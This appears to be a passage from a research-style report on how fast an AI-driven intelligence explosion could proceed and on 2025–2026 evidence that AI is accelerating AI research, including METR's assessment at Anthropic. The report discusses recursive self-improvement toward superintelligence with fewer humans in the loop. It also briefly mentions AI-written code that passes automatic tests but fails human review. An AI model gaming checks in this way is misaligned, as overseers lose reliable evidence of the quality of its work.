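### How short a round could get

The improvement loops that could contribute to an intelligence explosion take very different amounts of time per round. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds. A better method of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, takes months to find and apply. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, would probably take decades at the human pace. Ord expects that AI could shorten all of these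 times substantially but that each has a minimum, and that the fastest loops would soon stall if the slower ones did not improve.

He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. A regulator could then see whether the rounds were still getting shorter.

Researchers have modelled training time in more detail than any other delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that developers can use a more efficient method to train either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time. In its central case, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of research doubles. A sixth doubling would then allow training runs to be half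 as long. Research would still accelerate, but each doubling of its pace would take about 20% longer than it would without retraining.

That estimate assumes training runs will already have been getting shorter for some time when AI takes over all the research. If automation came suddenly, the first runs would still be long and the delay would be greater. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinity if software efficiency initially doubles about every month.

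| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These curves reach infinity only because the model lets training runs become shorter without limit. If training runs have a minimum length, as Ord expects, the curves would eventually become exponential, so the dates matter less than the comparison between columns. Retraining makes the process take roughly two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. Improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or cheaper ways to run a finished model, could make it faster.

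Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit with a smooth equation in which improvements affect research only after a delay. His "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement raises the productivity of research with how much productivity falls as ideas get harder to find. If the number is above 1, a small extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. More research effort makes it grow faster, but only up to a limit:

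fastest growth rate = ln(reproduction number) / delay

If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is half a year (Burtsev's illustrative figure), an extra gain can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are. Halving the delay would double the maximum growth rate.

### The phases of an explosion

If rounds have a minimum length, growth after they reach it will be linear if each round adds a fixed amount, or exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Ord finds the exponential case quite plausible. An explosion would then begin with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers. As AI took over the work, rounds would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once rounds reached their minimum length, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than at the start. It would level off near whichever ceiling on Ord's list came first.

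A made-up example shows how much AI could improve during the middle phases. Each round doubles the efficiency of AI software. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month.

| Rounds completed | Years since the start | Length of the next round | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 7.1 months | 32 times |
| 10 | 6.5 | 4.2 months | 1,024 times |
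| 20 | 8.8 | 1.5 months | 1 million times |
| 24 | 9.2 | 1 month | 17 million times |
| 33 | 9.95 | 1 month | 8.6 billion times |
| 40 | 10.5 | 1 month | 1.1 trillion times |

Without the one-month minimum, efficiency would go to infinity at exactly ten years. With it, software is 8.6 billion times more efficient by then, compared with 1,024 times if every round had taken a year. The last row is about at the limit Forethought estimated for software improvement, so growth would probably be levelling off before then. In this example, that limit strongly affects the final efficiency, while the minimum round length delays reaching it by only a few months.

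The example assumes that every round doubles efficiency, even as the rounds get shorter and ideas get harder to find. More AI researchers would have to make up for both, and that depends on whether so many can usefully work at once.

### How much research can happen at once

A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many robots, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double progress, because making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that extra researchers help only to the extent that people or machines can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

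Standard models already allow for some duplicated effort. If the exponent λ in the research equation is 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times faster. Improvements that used to take a year would take about two hours, or seconds with still more researchers. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

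Better tools could raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them in parallel. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, which would explain why the limit doesn't show up in historical estimates of r. Automation could reverse this by making researchers plentiful.

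He describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

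The research equation is simpler than Trammell's model, but it gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. The first row of the table repeats the earlier case, in which λ is 0.6, β is 0.3, r is 2, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. In the other rows, the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once rises more slowly than efficiency.

| Rise in useful researchers per 1% rise in efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
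|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81% | 4.7 years |
| 0.75% | 90% | 6.5 years |
| 0.5% | 100% | 10 years |
| 0.25% | 111% | 16.7 years |

In the last two rows, progress doesn't accelerate even though r is well above 1. So an estimate of r above 1 isn't enough to predict an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though an estimate below 1 would still be evidence against one.

### Experiments in sequence and researchers in step

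Many computations are delayed because they have to wait for earlier ones. During training, for instance, each adjustment to a model starts from the result of the last. Extra chips let a developer run more experiments in parallel, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten an individual experiment. Developers also can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

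The arithmetic of embryo selection shows why running many experiments at once is a weak substitute for running them in sequence. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten experiments is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above. Five rounds of ten, each building on the best result so far, would gain 7.7 standard deviations if the gains added up, so fifty experiments in five rounds would beat a million at once. Real gains would add up less neatly, but the example shows why even a huge number of AI researchers might still have to wait for results.

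Coordination is the other source of delay. A million AI researchers would have to spread out over promising directions without duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Copies of the same model may be much better at this than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Raising that number further would again be a research problem, subject to the same limits.

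Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Developers should eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human teams, but current AI researchers are much less varied. AI could also speed up research without adding more copies, for example by becoming better at judging which experiments are worth running.

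Nobody has measured how fast the limit on parallel work rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model with public code. Researchers could see at what size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed time matters because long projects also slow down as the easy ideas run out, which is a separate effect. The record of past improvements to NanoGPT could also help, because improvements that work independently could have been found at the same time, while those that help only in combination probably had to come in order.

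### How large a jump could still be

Neither Ord nor Trammell argues that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce one, and objects mainly to confident forecasts of when it will happen.

Burtsev's simulations show how AI capability can jump even if the delay before AI improvements speed up research never shrinks. He sets an arbitrary frontier for capability and places human-level AI halfway there and superintelligence 80% of the way. Without feedback from AI to research, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. With feedback that always arrives half a year late, it takes between 53 years and about five months, depending on how strong the feedback is. Nobody has measured that strength, so these figures are not forecasts. The transition can take less time than the delay because research continues in the meantime,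 helped by a steady stream of improvements made half a year earlier.

A minimum time for each round and a limit on parallel work therefore make the most extreme curves much less plausible, especially those that fit decades of progress into days. They are weaker reasons to expect a slow transition. If each round doubles the efficiency of AI software, a thousandfold improvement takes ten rounds, which is ten months if a round can be done in a month and ten years if it can't be done in less than a year.

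## Is AI research already speeding itself up? (2025–November 2026)

The speed of a possible intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up building better AI. Before 2025 there was little to measure. Since then, evaluators and AI companies have timed programmers, surveyed researchers, measured code output and tracked how fast new models improve. A large gain on one measure can come with a much smaller gain on another. An engineer who writes code eight times faster may finish projects only twice as fast, and progress on the company's models may speed up even less, because every idea has to wait for experiments and training runs.

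### Timing programmers and asking them

METR (2025) ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. This shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. The programmers used the tools of early 2025, so the trial is no guide to what AI could do in late 2026.

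In a follow-up trial by METR (2026), many developers would no longer take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the measured speed-up was likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought developers had probably become faster since early 2025 but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

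Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks that were not worth doing before. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

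### Anthropic's account of its own work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives internal figures on how Claude models were changing the company's research. It reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May.

Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Engineers also use code for less important things when it takes little effort to produce. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that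 long.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, nonetheless used the figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working, though others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. If writing code used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code still needs as much planning and discussion as before, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI sped up the other work too or that engineers now put less thought into each line, and we can't tell which from the number of lines.

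In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent said that Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey had too few people and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

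Repeating the same test on each new model gives firmer evidence. Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster without changing the results. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against expecting such gains in real training. But the comparison between models is sound, and it shows a large improvement in less than a year.

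In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, with computing that cost $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

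Claude was meanwhile writing code faster than Anthropic's staff could review it, so review became the next bottleneck. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's estimate that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI expected a similar bottleneck to Anthropic's and warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures. It said that people still decided which ideas to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

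### Deciding what to try next

A company's progress depends heavily on choosing which experiments to run, and Anthropic regarded judgement about such choices as the main advantage people still had. To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then compared each answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's answer as better 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

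These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. On these figures, a model would beat the researchers overall only if the researchers chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The test is useful for tracking improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude had better judgement than the people it worked with.

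People who know a question well can be harder to satisfy. In "shadow evaluations" in August 2026, an AI agent attempted human authors' research questions, and the authors rejected its attempts.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these tests measures how fast a company's models are improving overall. METR tried to measure this directly at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

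Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score so that researchers can compare models over several years, even as old tests become too easy. The index behaves much like a logarithmic scale, so when it rises in a straight line, the length of task that AI can complete grows exponentially. If the index rises twice as fast, that length doubles in half the time. Anthropic's June figures roughly fit this, since the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four.

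METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

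Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining almost as much in one year as they previously would have in two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how difficult the test questions are give a wider range, from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

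METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's older models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability.

METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence it could not publish. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration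 over the next year, but outsiders can't check METR's reasons.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

One person METR interviewed said AI helped researchers try many more experiments, including some they would once have skipped because each idea took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI.

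### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, describes two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

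In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. According to Brinsa, a confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

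In its first filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's figures showed that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis, but the statement is evidence of Anthropic's expectations and adds no new measurement of acceleration. The measured figure of 1.9 is too uncertain to show whether the company was above or below 2. METR also compared recent progress with the average over an earlier period, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate.

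### Did something else cause the faster pace?

In November, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointing out that progress at the frontier had already doubled in pace once, in 2024. AI agents were too weak then to explain that acceleration. It came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had begun to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

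Each company sped up once. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, one might expect the frontier as a whole to have doubled its pace twice, to four times its pre-2024 speed. Anthropic may simply have started training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. An analysis by Epoch AI supports part of this explanation. On three of its four measures of ability, reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models, but the fourth showed no acceleration.

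This explanation would account for the timing and for the smaller acceleration across all developers. It fits less well with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, but METR based that view partly on evidence it could not publish. Both explanations could be true. A new training method could have started the faster pace, and AI assistance could have kept it going after the method's easiest gains ran out.

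The faster pace may also be partly a single jump, since Mythos Preview scored far higher than Anthropic's earlier models. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new trend, which was 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the earlier one. METR's data counted against a jump alone but fitted a jump combined with moderate acceleration quite well. The user guessed that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and had only recently reached twice the old rate. The chart has too few models, and its error bars are too wide, to confirm this.

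The newest internal models make it harder to attribute all of the acceleration to a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. After a single jump, the trend would look less steep as more models followed at the old pace, so the higher estimate suggests a lasting change.

### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

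In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. The result also seems hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra argues that the two figures are compatible because doubling overall progress would require speeding up researchers about tenfold.

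Her argument starts from effective compute. Suppose that better algorithms supplied a share *s* of its growth before the acceleration. If training compute kept growing at the same pace, algorithms had to supply all the extra growth, so

speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/*s*

Algorithmic progress had to become 3 times as fast if *s* was one-half, and 2.5 times as fast if *s* was two-thirds. The growth rates Genewein and colleagues estimated for the whole field imply that *s* was about 0.45, which gives 3.2 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

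Cotra also accounts for the computing power that experiments need. She assumes it matters as much as labour, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so progress rises with the square root of labour. To make progress 2 to 3 times as fast without extra experiments, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. A company could once offset this by hiring more people, but its staff is still growing at about the old rate. So after several months at the faster pace, AI must help each researcher more than it did at the start to maintain that pace. For this reason, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

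The result is sensitive to how well thinking can replace experiments. The table uses Cotra's equal weights but leaves out her final adjustment.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of researchers needed for twice the algorithmic progress | For three times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | no finite speed-up is enough | impossible |

If the elasticity were as low as 0.5, faster researchers alone could not have produced the acceleration that Cotra infers. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore some evidence against a severe shortage of experiments at Anthropic so far. A shortage could still develop later, because the same supply of chips would limit research more as researchers got faster.

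The size of the acceleration matters just as much. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made overall progress 32% faster. With *s* at one-half, algorithmic progress became 1.64 times as fast, which required researchers to work only 2.7 times as fast, far below the staff's own estimate of 12. The agreement between the polls and Cotra's calculation is weak support for either, because the polls are unreliable and modest changes to the calculation greatly change its result.

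Cotra's figure refers to researchers doing everything ten times faster. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve less, and she doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

She then considers a feedback loop in which better models would speed up researchers further, and the researchers would produce still better models sooner. The simplest extrapolation, she writes, implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and quotes a slower projection by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is nearly fully automated by the end of that year.

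Such extrapolations hold only if the gains compound, which one year of data can't establish. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace. If it stays there, the next three years will bring six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again each year, they will bring 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 years of progress. Both scenarios are consistent with the past year's data. Which is closer to what happens depends on the returns to research, the supply of chips and how long each round of improvement takes.

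Even if Cotra's extrapolation is wrong, her argument still shows that AI may already be doing much more of the research work than a doubling of progress suggests, because progress also depends on experiments and training compute. The pace of new models could therefore be a late warning sign.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR's estimate of twice the old pace applies only to well-specified tasks. The index consists of tests with clear answers, and AI companies train their models heavily on such problems. METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

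METR gave an AI agent a small set of the real tasks used in the 2025 programming trial. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review, because a test of whether code runs can miss poor design or missing documentation. Later models are much better, and by mid-2026 many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as the code people wrote there. But a developer can improve a model's score on automatic tests faster than it improves the qualities those tests don't measure.

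Poor transfer would not necessarily stop the loop. Much AI research consists of checkable work, such as making a program faster or lowering a model's error rate, and Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A system that excelled only at such work could still speed up the development of the next model. Transfer would affect how general the resulting intelligence was, and whether AI could take over the parts of research where nobody can quickly tell a good decision from a bad one. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle this either, because a computer can check a proof.

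In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 20 update on publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In the spring, Mythos Preview could already complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to create and to time because experts have to work on them for days. Research projects that last months are the most relevant to automation and the hardest to turn into a test.

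### Acceleration with people still in the loop

METR's best estimate, the faster growth in task length and the repeated tests on new models together provide fairly strong evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, though the size of the speedup and AI's share of it remain uncertain. But people were part of every round of improvement. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life" that this might come soon.

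Nobody has observed a series of models in which each builds the next without human researchers, or in which the gains keep growing from one generation to the next. If better training methods caused a one-time acceleration, the index should continue in a straight line at its new slope, whereas if AI's help is compounding, the slope should steepen again, even when the company's staff and training compute grow no faster than before.
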